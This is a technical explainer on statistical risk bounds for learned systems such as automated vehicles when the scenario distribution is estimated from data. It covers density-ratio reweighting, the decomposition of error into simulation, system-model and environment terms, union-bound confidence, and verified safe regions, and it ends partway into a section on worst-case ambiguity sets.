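# Bounding the expected harm of a learned system when the distribution of scenarios is estimated from data

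## Expected harm as an average over scenarios

A risk bound for a learned system is an upper limit on the average harm the system causes, backed by a proof or a statistical argument. Learned systems, such as the software that drives a robotaxi or the neural network that detects people on a railway track, get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The average is over the situations the system will meet in use, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so engineers estimate them from driving logs, accident records, expert judgement or simulated traffic. Any error in the estimates changes the risk that the bound covers.

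### Scenarios, harm and frequency

A scenario, written $x$, is one complete situation that the system may face. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, follow the usual definition in vehicle testing, in which a scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. A full description may need the position, speed and heading of every vehicle at every moment, but simple cases need much less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a test in which a human-driven car cuts into the lane of an automated vehicle. They assume that the human driver holds a constant speed and does not react, so two numbers define the scenario, the gap between the cars and their relative speed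 when the cut-in begins.

The harm function $f(x)$ gives the harm that the system causes in scenario $x$. Here it equals 1 if the automated vehicle crashes and 0 if it does not, though a cost in injuries or money could take the place of the 1. The scenario distribution $P$ gives the probability with which each scenario occurs in real use. A car that cuts in close ahead while travelling much more slowly is dangerous, but most cut-ins leave plenty of room. The expected risk puts harm and frequency together:

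$$R = \mathbb{E}_P[f(x)] = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of $P$. When $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, $R$ is the probability that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from real use. A figure per scenario becomes a figure per mile once the exposure is known, meaning how often that class of scenario occurs per mile or per hour. If a vehicle meets one cut-in every 50 miles and crashes in one cut-in out of a million, cut-ins add one crash per 50 million miles.

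Long before automated driving, software engineers used the term "operational profile" for a list of the classes of input a program will receive, with the frequency of each in actual operation. For a vehicle, the classes might be cut-ins, pedestrian crossings and left turns across traffic. If class $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of all scenarios and the system fails in a fraction $r_i$ of the scenarios in that class, then $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$.

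An operational design domain, by contrast, specifies the conditions in which a system is designed to work, but not how often each occurs. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in mid-2024 the domain of the robotaxi company Waymo included nearly all non-freeway roads with speed limits up to 50 mph. That description doesn't specify how many miles are driven on quiet residential streets and how many outside nightclubs. The design domain can also differ from the conditions on the road. The standard ISO 34503 distinguishes the two, and *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) notes that the real conditions are often broader.

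### Safe in every scenario, or safe on average

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims one might try to prove about such a system. The first is that no scenario is unsafe, so $f(x) = 0$ for every possible $x$. The second is that the average harm stays below a threshold, $\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)] < \theta$, which permits failures as long as they are rare enough. Only the second claim depends on the scenario distribution $P$. To prove the first, an engineer needs to know that the list of scenarios is complete, but not how often each one occurs.

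All-case proof would be the obvious choice if it were achievable for a car in traffic, but He and colleagues know of no automated vehicle for which anyone has achieved it. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the available proof methods tend to be conservative, treating many harmless states as dangerous. Even in principle, no software can prevent every crash, because some cut-ins leave no vehicle enough room to stop. Liu and colleagues label these infeasible and exclude them from their test of basic competence. An all-case claim needs such exclusions, whereas an average can include unavoidable crashes, weighted by how often they happen. Other fields already use thresholds on the average; He and colleagues cite $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft and $10^{-4}$ per item for robots that handle objects.

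An average can hide a group that fares badly. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a detector that must miss at most one person in $10^{8}$ on a railway track. It misses light-skinned people at a rate of $10^{-10}$ and dark-skinned people at $2 \times 10^{-8}$. If the two groups are equally common, the overall rate is about half a percent above the limit, so the system almost meets the requirement even though one group faces 200 times the risk of the other. Wiesbrock proposes applying the threshold to each group separately. Each group's rate is still an average over everything else that varies within the group.

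### One classifier, three error rates

Another example from Wiesbrock shows how much the mix of scenarios can matter. A classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker wants to promise a customer 90% accuracy. The customer hires two testers, who each choose 1,000 images.

| Images | Dogs | Cats | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester who chose mostly cats | 100 | 900 | 94% | 6% |
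| Tester who chose mostly dogs | 900 | 100 | 86% | 14% |
| Mix in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so the promise holds, though not by much. Let the harm function be 1 for a wrong answer and let $w$ be the share of dogs. The expected risk is then

$$R = 0.15\,w + 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.05 + 0.10\,w$$

and the maker keeps the promise exactly as long as dogs make up no more than half of the pictures. Nothing about the classifier changes along this line. Neither tester miscounted, and larger samples would not have helped: with a million images in the same proportions they would report 94% and 86% again.

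Both testers can correct their results without new photographs. They weight the two accuracies by the German proportions, $\tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\%$, which gives 90.7%. For the tester with 900 dogs, this amounts to counting each dog image 0.48 times and each cat image 5.7 times. These factors are density ratios, meaning how many times as likely a scenario is in reality as in the test. The corrected result is more sensitive to an unlucky draw of cat pictures, because those 100 pictures now carry 57% of the weight.

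Weighting by species also assumes that the photographs of each species are representative. The figure of 85% for dogs is an average over breeds and coat colours, so it will be off if the testers photographed the wrong mix of dogs, and the weighting will not correct it. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though according to the same report, hardly anyone could do this systematically with realistic resources.

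### Risk belongs to a system in its surroundings

Road data show the same effect. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at a rate 8.4 times higher in Memphis than in Boston. A national average is off by a factor of three in both cities, too high for Boston and too low for Memphis. Part of the gap between the cities comes from differences in their drivers rather than their surroundings.

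Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of place. They divided three US counties into cells of a little over one square kilometre and computed the human crash rate in each cell. Then they averaged these rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo's vehicles had driven there. This is the same correction as in the cat and dog example, with map cells in place of species. In San Francisco, the reweighted human crash rate was 10% to 47% higher than the ordinary county average, depending on how severe a crash had to be to count. In Los Angeles County, it was between 7% lower and 34% higher.

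Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues later also adjusted for time, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. They estimated that human drivers driving in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's fleet would be involved in crashes at 1.41 to 1.71 times the average rate. The hours matter because human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., when only 1.5% of human mileage occurs, while Waymo reports that its fleet does proportionally four times as much overnight driving. Both studies come from Waymo's own researchers, and a higher human benchmark makes the company's vehicles look better. However, the arithmetic can be checked, and an upward adjustment is what one would expect for a taxi service with many late-night riders.

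An automated vehicle's advantage over people can also vary with place. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The whole comparison includes 64 driverless crashes, and the Austin sample was small, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

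A car's expected risk can change with the season, even in the same city and with the same software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that drives the same streets in winter and in summer. Rain, darkness and dense traffic can occur in both seasons, so a list of possible scenarios would barely distinguish them. In their illustration, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Suppose the car fails in one adverse scenario per 1,000 and in one ordinary scenario per 100,000. Its expected risk is then about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in winter and $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ in summer.

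The system also affects which scenarios arise. Liu and colleagues point out that a vehicle that keeps out of its neighbours' blind spots will meet fewer sudden cut-ins. In the notation of He and colleagues, $P$ therefore depends on the behaviour of both the system and its environment. A scenario distribution measured with one vehicle may not fit its successor, even on the same roads.

### Where the estimated distribution comes from

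Nobody can observe $P$ directly, so every calculation of $R$ uses an estimate, $\hat{P}$. Driving logs are the most direct source. Liu and colleagues fit the gaps and relative speeds of their cut-ins to records of human driving, and they build a simulated traffic environment from similar data. Logs contain very few crashes, so a simulator can reproduce everyday traffic well and still produce crashes at the wrong rate. To address this, they add human error by hand. At each time step, a simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, and the team adjusts these probabilities until the mix of crash types resembles official statistics. $\hat{P}$ is therefore based on driving logs for common events and on crash statistics for rare ones.

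Scenario databases are collections of test cases, and the frequencies in them reflect how people assembled the collection. Checking whether those frequencies match real use requires outside data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe earlier work that took such data from OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. These sources usually cover one factor at a time, while risk often depends on combinations of factors. Five factors with two values each (such as clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road) already produce 32 combinations, and a limited set of observations may contain almost no examples of some of them.

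Experts can fill such gaps by supplying frequencies for single factors and stating how the factors depend on each other. Wiesbrock organises these judgements in a probabilistic ontology, a structured catalogue of scenario classes with a probability for each. Generative models of traffic, a newer option, learn from recorded data to produce new scenarios, so nobody has to write the distribution down. However, the result is harder to check because, as He and colleagues observe, the distribution is often implicit, irregular and high-dimensional, and its distance from the real one is hard to measure.

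None of these sources removes the problem. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components situation by situation, reports that many methods evaluate risk at the level of scenarios but still handle uncertain or changing operational profiles poorly. It cites a survey by Lu and colleagues of risk assessment for automated driving.

### What a confidence level covers

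Risk bounds usually come with a confidence level $1-\alpha$, such as 95%. Suppose a tester draws $N$ scenarios independently and the system passes all of them. If its true failure probability were $\varepsilon$ or more, the probability of passing all $N$ would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The tester can therefore state with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$ that the failure probability is below $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 95% confidence, the tester needs 2,995 scenarios without a failure.

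The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that this particular vehicle is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues explain, for a similar statement of their own, that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the stated limits would hold in at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the repetitions. Calculating the probability that this vehicle is safe enough requires a Bayesian argument, which starts from a stated prior belief about the failure rate.

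All the imagined repetitions draw their scenarios from the same source. If that source is $\hat{P}$, the confidence level accounts only for bad luck in the draw. The tester who chose mostly cats could photograph a million animals in those proportions and report an error rate very close to 6% with 99.9% confidence, but the error rate in Germany would still be 9.3%.

### Why covering many scenarios is not enough

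Driving at random until enough crashes have accumulated would take millions or billions of miles, so much of the industry picks out difficult scenarios and tests them in simulators or on test tracks. A coverage measure records how much of the space of scenarios developers have tried. Zhao and colleagues argue that even 100% coverage by such a measure leaves the residual risk unknown. The formula $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ shows why. Testers who have covered every class still don't know the share $w_i$ of each class in real use, and they lack a good value for $r_i$ unless they ran many tests within the class.

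A team can also find and repair many faults without reducing risk much. The paper cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing dozens of those could reduce the expected risk less than repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

In a small model by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has a single fault, which causes a failure with probability $q$ per random scenario, and testers who come across it repair it completely. After $t$ random tests the expected failure probability is $q(1-q)^t$. Suppose the testers instead divide the scenarios into $n$ classes and spread the same $t$ tests evenly, with the fault confined to one class. Even spreading does better than random testing when that class makes up much less than $1/n$ of real use, and worse when it makes up much more. With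 100 classes, a class that accounts for 0.1% of driving gets ten times as many tests as it would under random testing, while one that accounts for 10% gets a tenth as many. Real vehicles have more than one fault and repairs do not always work, so the model is a proof of concept, as Zhao and colleagues call it. It still shows that testers need to know something about $P$ to tell which method is better.

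They accept that results from selected scenarios can still support a risk estimate, provided that the tester supplies the frequency of each class and of the scenarios within it. They leave open how to obtain those frequencies accurately and keep them current as roads change.

### Risk, uncertainty and the question for a bound

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gave an early account of this difficulty in terms of decision theory. Risk is the expected harm when the distribution of outcomes is known, uncertainty means that the distribution is unknown or only partly known, and safety means reducing both. Varshney kept risk and uncertainty separate, although some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty, which would remove the distinction. The reason was practical. Standard machine learning minimises average error on a training sample and assumes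 that the sample comes from the true distribution, but it may come from a different one. Even a sample from the true distribution may contain nothing from its sparse regions, where the system's behaviour then depends on the learning method's built-in assumptions.

In these terms, calculating $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[f(x)]$ deals with risk, and the possible difference between $\hat{P}$ and $P$ is uncertainty. He and colleagues treat that difference as one of three sources of error in a simulated estimate, along with the finite number of runs and the imperfect model of the system. More computing time reduces the error from finite runs but does not correct a wrong $\hat{P}$.

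The effect of an error in $\hat{P}$ depends on the system as well as on the size of the error. For the cat and dog classifier, misjudging the share of dogs by one percentage point changes the error rate by a tenth of a point. A vehicle might instead fail in every scenario of one rare class and in no others. If that class makes up one in a million scenarios in the logs but ten in a million in reality, the risk is ten times the calculated figure, although the estimated frequency was off by only nine in a million. A developer who has proved that $\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[f(x)]$ lies below $\theta$ wants to claim the same of $\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)]$, but the bound may not hold if $\hat{P}$ is wrong.

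## How an error in the estimated distribution enters the bound

The main theorem of He and colleagues is an inequality with one term for each of the three sources of error in a simulated estimate: the finite number of runs (simulation error), the imperfect model of the system (system-model error), and the estimated environment (environment error). They posted the paper as a preprint in June 2025 and revised it in July, and the listing for the revised version gives no journal.

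### From simulated failures to real ones

The derivation needs four numbers. Let $\hat{R}_n$ be the share of failures among $n$ simulated scenarios. With endless runs this share would settle at $\hat{R}$, the risk of the simulated system in the simulated environment. If the real system replaces the simulated one while the environment stays simulated, the risk becomes $R'$. The expected risk $R$ is that of the real system in the real environment. Moving from $\hat{R}_n$ to $R$ one change at a time gives

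$$R = \hat{R}_n + (\hat{R}-\hat{R}_n) + (R'-\hat{R}) + (R-R')$$

Everything on the right except $R$ cancels, so the equation is always true. No difference exceeds its own absolute value, and therefore

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R}_n + \underbrace{|\hat{R}-\hat{R}_n|}_{\text{simulation error}} + \underbrace{|R'-\hat{R}|}_{\text{system-model error}} + \underbrace{|R-R'|}_{\text{environment error}}$$

If the right-hand side is below the threshold $\theta$, so is the true risk, which completes the proof. The absolute values make the bound somewhat looser than necessary, because a simulator with too many dangerous scenarios raises the bound when it could have lowered it. A developer who can show that the simulator overestimates the danger may drop the environment term.

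Suppose a car fails only in rain. The simulated camera images are too clear, so the simulated car fails less often in rain than the real one. The simulator also produces too little rain.

| System | Environment | Share of rain | Failures per 1,000 rainy scenarios | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 10% | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Real | Simulated | 10% | 5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Real | Real | 14% | 5 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
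| Simulated | Real | 14% | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

The system-model error is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ and the environment error is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Adding both to the simulated risk gives the true risk of 7.0 × 10⁻⁴.

The last row of the table isn't used in the proof, but it shows an easy mistake. A team without access to the real car might measure the environment error on the simulated one and get only 0.4 × 10⁻⁴. Adding this and the system-model error of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ to the simulated risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ gives a supposed bound of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is below the true risk. The two errors interact, because extra rain raises the risk more for a car that handles rain worse. The environment error in the inequality therefore refers to the real system. The proof could also take the steps in the other order, with the environment error measured on the simulated car, but then the team would have to measure the system-model error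 in real traffic.

### Only mismatch on failures counts

Keep the real system fixed, and let $p$ and $\hat{p}$ be the densities of the scenarios it meets in the real and in the estimated environment. The environment error is then

$$\left|\int f(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-\hat{p}(x)\bigr)\,dx\right|$$

Scenarios with $f(x)=0$ add nothing to the integral. If $F$ is the set of scenarios in which the system fails, the error reduces to $|P(F)-\hat{P}(F)|$. A simulator can have far too many buses and far too few cyclists and still have zero environment error if failures occur at the right total rate. Errors within $F$ can cancel, for instance when the simulator produces too many rear-end crashes and too few collisions with pedestrians by the same amount. Conversely, a nearly perfect simulator can have a large error relative to the risk if it gets the probability of one rare, dangerous class of scenarios wrong.

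The problem would be much easier if developers knew $F$. Mostly they don't, and when they discover part of it they usually repair the software, which changes $F$. He et al. recommend proving the bound again after every software update, and they know of no effective method in practical use for handling updates. They treat an update as a source of system-model error. An update can also change the environment error, even if the traffic and the simulator stay the same, because a scenario whose frequency the simulator gets badly wrong may be harmless for one version of the software and fatal for the next. Later changes in traffic also count as environment error, although He et al. expect most of the environment to be stable for long periods.

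Running more simulations doesn't reduce the error in the estimated distribution. Even the roughly 3.8 billion ordinary runs needed to measure a simulated risk of 10⁻⁷ to within 10% at 95% confidence would leave that error unchanged.

### Putting a limit on each term

He and colleagues define the three errors without computing them. Nobody could compute them exactly, because each contains a risk that is itself unknown. A usable bound needs an upper limit on each error, and a limit that comes from data has some probability of being wrong. Call these probabilities $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$. The probability that at least one limit is wrong is at most their sum, a fact known as the union bound, so the final risk bound holds with confidence of at least

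$$1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2-\alpha_3$$

Three limits that each hold with 95% confidence all hold together with at least 85% confidence, even if the three mistakes aren't independent. A team that wants 95% overall has to choose error probabilities for the three limits that add up to no more than 5%.

Splitting the 5% error probability equally among the three terms is rarely best. If no simulation run fails, the number of runs needed is proportional to $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the error probability allotted to the simulation. Reducing $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.1% therefore takes only 2.3 times as many runs. Simulated runs are usually cheaper than road data, so it makes sense to allot 0.1% to the simulation error and the other 4.9% to the two terms that depend on real measurements.

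For the simulation error, He and colleagues suggest a confidence interval from the central limit theorem, but warn that rare failures can make the necessary number of runs impractical. Rare failures also cause a problem when a sample contains none, because its estimated spread is then zero and the usual formula gives an interval of zero width around zero. Exact binomial limits avoid this problem. The same paper mentions one example, the Clopper–Pearson limits, in connection with statistical model checking.

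The system-model error is harder to bound, because doing so requires comparing the simulation with the real machine. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method in which the experimenter draws $N$ random pairs of a state and an input, compares the model's prediction with the system's actual response for each pair, and records the largest difference. With confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, the difference for a new pair from the same distribution will exceed that maximum with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

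The result limits a difference in behaviour, measured for instance in metres, which the team must then convert into a risk. Suppose each comparison covers a whole scenario and the largest difference is half a metre. If the simulated car keeps more than half a metre from every obstacle, the real car will avoid a collision, except with probability $\varepsilon$. That $\varepsilon$ goes into the risk bound. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence would require about 30 million comparisons with the real car. The method also assumes that the pairs come from one fixed distribution. If that distribution differs from the one in real use, measuring the system-model error introduces an environment error.

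Error probabilities can add up quickly within a single term, as in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026). The paper bounds the average difference between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator with random noise. For each variable that describes the robot, the proof has one error probability for estimating the average at a grid of sampled states and another for extending the result between the grid points. It uses the union bound to add these probabilities across all variables. A small wheeled robot has three variables (two coordinates and a heading), so there are six probabilities. If each is 1%, the guarantee has 94% confidence.

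The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires little information about the noise but many runs for high confidence. The number of runs grows with $1/\alpha$, so lowering $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.1% takes 50 times as many runs, compared with 2.3 times for failure-free tests. The inequality is also applied to one state and input at a time, so a statement about all the grid points together would require adding their error probabilities.

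Sangeerth and colleagues also show why this term matters. An earlier method treated the difference between model and simulator as deterministic. When they ran a controller designed by that method 1,000 times from the same starting point, the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their own method accounts for randomness in this difference, but they assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, so the difference between the simulator and the real robot still has no measured limit.

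### Additive and multiplicative error

Suppose the car's simulated risk is 10⁻⁷, the threshold is 10⁻⁶, and the simulation and system-model errors are zero. Whether this tenfold margin is large enough depends on how the team describes the possible error in $\hat{P}$.

One description uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $\hat{P}$ give to any one event. Failure is an event, so the environment error cannot exceed this distance. If the distance is 0.001, then

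$$R \le 10^{-7} + 0.001 \approx 0.001$$

which is a thousand times the threshold. The limit is also close to the worst that can happen. A distribution that takes 0.001 of the probability away from ordinary driving and moves it to failures would have a distance of 0.001 from $\hat{P}$ and a risk of almost exactly 0.001.

To prove this way that the system meets the threshold, the team would need a distance of at most 9 × 10⁻⁷. That limit applies to the estimated probability of every event, including events unrelated to crashes. If about half of all driving took place on wet roads, the team would have to know that share to within 0.00009 percentage points, which takes more than a trillion independent observations. Almost all of that work would go into measuring things that don't affect the risk.

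The density ratio $p(x)/\hat{p}(x)$ describes the error as a factor. Suppose that no failure scenario is more than 3 times as likely in reality as in the estimate. Then

$$P(F)=\int_F \frac{p(x)}{\hat{p}(x)}\,\hat{p}(x)\,dx \;\le\; 3\,\hat{P}(F) = 3\times10^{-7}$$

and the car meets the threshold with room to spare. Even a ratio of 10 would only just use up the margin. A factor of 3 is a rough estimate by most standards, but here it's far more useful than a distance of 0.001, because it is relative to a very small risk. An additive limit has to be small compared with the threshold itself. For common failures the difference matters much less: an additive error of 0.001 would hardly affect a classifier that is wrong 9% of the time.

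A multiplicative limit also multiplies the other two errors. Suppose the team observes 10 failures in 100 million runs, so that $\hat{R}_n = 10^{-7}$. An exact binomial limit puts the risk of the simulated system below 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ with 99% confidence. Say the team also has a limit of 10⁻⁷ on the system-model error and a limit of 3 on the density ratio, each with 98% confidence. The real system in the simulated environment then has a risk of at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, and in the real environment the limit is

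$$3 \times (2.0 + 1.0)\times 10^{-7} = 9.0\times 10^{-7}$$

with overall confidence of at least 95%. The bound is still below the threshold, but what looked like a tenfold margin has nearly gone.

A weakness of the ratio is that it becomes infinite for any scenario that can happen in reality but that the simulator never produces. Someone might have left out mattresses falling from trucks, for example. The remedy is to add back the real probability of the failures that break the limit. If $B$ is the set of failure scenarios with a ratio above 3, then

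$$R \le 3\,\hat{P}(F) + P(B)$$

In the simple example, $P(B)$ may be as large as 7 × 10⁻⁷. The bound again includes an additive error, but now only for failures that the simulator misses or makes much too rare.

He and colleagues suggest estimating the density ratio and then improving the simulator where the mismatch is large. A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell recorded scenarios from simulated ones. If the two sets are of equal size and the classifier gives a scenario a 75% probability of being real, the estimated ratio is 3. But recorded driving contains very few failures, so the classifier has the least data in the region where the team needs the ratio for the bound. The classifier also gives only an estimate, while the team needs an upper limit on the ratio with a stated confidence.

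The same contrast between additive and relative accuracy appears in the simulation error. *RECREG* (2026), on keeping a reinforcement-learning system out of unsafe states, uses a general formula for the number of simulated paths. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ paths to estimate a failure probability to within 10⁻⁷, whereas 30 million paths without a failure are enough to show that the probability is below 10⁻⁷. The formula gives such a large number because it also covers failure probabilities near one half, where random variation is much greater.

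### Errors that build up during a scenario

Many simulators produce a scenario step by step, choosing what everyone does next from what has happened so far. A small error at each step can grow into a large error in the distribution of whole scenarios. *RECREG* limits the accumulated error to an amount proportional to the number of steps, and treats this error separately from the error of running finitely many paths.

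Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove a similar limit for a very different task. They had a language model manage two human workers in Cairo who were assembling desk lamps, and then built a simulation of the workers, the shops and the city. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the total variation distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next step, given the history up to step $t$. If the quantity of interest is a failure probability, their result becomes

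$$|R-R'| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_t\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the average is over the histories that the system encounters in reality. A simulator may therefore be wrong about situations that the system never reaches. That is useful, but it doesn't remove the problem of additive error. A 30-second traffic scenario with ten updates per second has 300 steps. An error of one in a million per step allows an environment error of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and an environment error below 10⁻⁶ would require less than 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per step.

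Better analysis is unlikely to tighten this kind of bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites work by Lobel and Parr showing that the dependence on the number of steps and the size of the errors is already tight. Improving the bound requires a better simulator or additional assumptions, such as a limit on the density ratio.

Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the errors per step, so their bound has no numerical value either, but they do separate the errors by what would reduce them. Bias arises when the simulator departs from the facts that its builders gave it, and audits can catch some of it. Estimation error arises from small samples. Technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and estimating that rate to within 0.1 at 90% confidence would take about 65 cases. Coverage error arises from situations that nobody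 observed, such as the missing mattress in the road traffic example. More observations of the same shops wouldn't reduce it, and none of Ahmed and Khalil's checks measures it.

### What a region proved safe can improve

He and colleagues propose combining simulation with formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly in every case of some kind. Engineers choose a set of scenarios $\Omega$ and prove that $f(x)=0$ throughout it, so statistical testing only has to cover scenarios outside $\Omega$. Ideally, $\Omega$ includes most normal driving and leaves a small set of unusual cases.

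The paper's supplement presents a second theorem, according to which this split reduces the overall error. Its algebra shows that the environment error stays the same. Since $f$ is zero inside $\Omega$,

$$\int_{x\notin\Omega} f(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-\hat{p}(x)\bigr)\,dx = \int f(x)\,\bigl(p(x)-\hat{p}(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

The proof removes only scenarios that contributed nothing. By the same argument, the system-model error doesn't change, and He and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to the simulation error.

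That undersells the idea in one respect. The error itself stays the same, but the team can prove a better limit on it. Let $q$ be the real probability of a scenario outside $\Omega$ and $\hat{q}$ the simulated one. All failures lie outside $\Omega$, so $P(F)$ is between 0 and $q$, and $\hat{P}(F)$ is between 0 and $\hat{q}$. Their difference therefore satisfies

$$|P(F)-\hat{P}(F)| \le \max(q,\hat{q})$$

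Suppose $q$ is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and $\hat{q}$ is 10⁻⁴. The environment error is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. This is one fifth of the limit given by a total variation distance of 0.001, but still 200 times the threshold.

The team can do better by estimating $q$ from driving logs, which is feasible because leaving $\Omega$ is much more common than crashing. If $r$ is the probability of failure given that the scenario is outside $\Omega$, the risk is $R = q\,r$. The team then needs the simulator only for $r$, and any error in $r$ is multiplied by $q$. With a simulated risk of 10⁻⁷ and $\hat{q}=10^{-4}$, the simulated value of $r$ is 0.001. The threshold of 10⁻⁶ permits a true value of up to 0.005. A total variation distance of 0.004 between the real and simulated scenarios outside $\Omega$ would therefore be small enough, whereas the distance for traffic as a whole had to be below 9 × 10⁻⁷.

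However, data about those scenarios are scarce. One logged scenario in 5,000 would fall outside $\Omega$, so a million logged scenarios would contain about 200 examples, far too few to establish a distance of 0.004 for complicated traffic. Still, the team can now collect data and improve the simulator for these scenarios alone.

All of this requires the proof to apply to the real system, but a proof about a model may not hold for the machine, as the 44 collisions in the robot simulations suggest. He and colleagues also consider proving safety in a simplified description of the scenarios, and acknowledge that this might omit some unusual cases. If any of the omitted cases lead to failure, $f$ is not zero throughout $\Omega$, and the team must add the probability of those cases to the bound.

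### Sampling outside the region

If the team simulates only scenarios outside $\Omega$, the share of failures estimates the simulated value of $r$. To obtain a risk, the team has to multiply that share by $\hat{q}$, the probability that the simulator produces such a scenario. The supplement by He and colleagues includes this weight, but the inequality in their main text omits it.

The unweighted inequality still holds, because its simulation error term includes the difference, but it becomes almost useless. In the example, the share of failures settles at 0.001 while the simulated risk is 10⁻⁷, so the simulation error term also settles at almost 0.001. The share of failures and the error term add up to about 0.002, or 2,000 times the threshold, no matter how many scenarios the team runs.

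The supplement takes the weight from the real distribution and assumes that the simulated ones have about the same weight. In the example, this assumption is off by a factor of 2 because the real car leaves $\Omega$ twice as often as the simulated one. Setting the two weights equal hides this factor, which is part of the environment error. A team should either use the simulated weight and account for the factor in the environment term, or take the weight from logs and include the measurement's uncertainty.

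With the correct weight, sampling outside $\Omega$ is much more efficient. On average, 1,000 scenarios outside $\Omega$ are what remains of 10 million ordinary ones after discarding those already proved safe. For the same number of runs $n$, the variance of the estimated risk changes from

$$\frac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\hat{R}(\hat{q}-\hat{R})}{n}$$

so the typical error falls by a factor of about 100. About 3,000 failure-free runs outside $\Omega$ show with 95% confidence that the simulated risk is below 10⁻⁷, in place of 30 million ordinary runs. This assumes that the team knows $\hat{q}$ accurately, which it can achieve by generating many scenarios and checking whether each one lies in $\Omega$, without simulating the car's response.

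The supplement makes a stronger claim, however. Its proof states that the simulation error is strictly smaller with $\Omega$ than without it, as if this held for every sample, which it does not. With 1,000 runs of each kind, ordinary sampling will almost certainly find no failures and estimate a risk of zero, which is too low by 10⁻⁷. Sampling outside $\Omega$ finds one failure on average, and each failure adds 10⁻⁷ to the estimate. It has a 37% chance of finding exactly one, which gives the right answer. If it finds none or two (55%), its error is the same as that of ordinary sampling, and if it finds three or more (about 8%), its error is larger. Its typical error is still much smaller than that of ordinary sampling, because once in 10,000 repetitions ordinary sampling would find a failure and estimate a risk of 0.001, ten thousand times too high.

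## The worst case over all distributions near the estimate

Sampling outside a region proved safe makes simulation cheaper, but the team still needs a limit on the environment error. One way to get it is to treat $\hat{P}$ as the centre of a whole region of distributions, the ambiguity set, and to prove the risk bound for every distribution in it. The usual recipe, as in *Continuous-Time Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control* (2026), is to collect $N$ independent samples and choose a radius large enough for the true distribution to lie inside with a prescribed confidence. If $D$ is the distance and $\rho$ the radius, then

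$$P(F) \;\le\; \max_{Q:\,D(Q,\hat{P})\le\rho} Q(F)$$

whenever $P$ is in the set, where $F$ is again the set of failure scenarios. Confidence of 95% that $P$ lies inside therefore becomes confidence of 95% in the bound.

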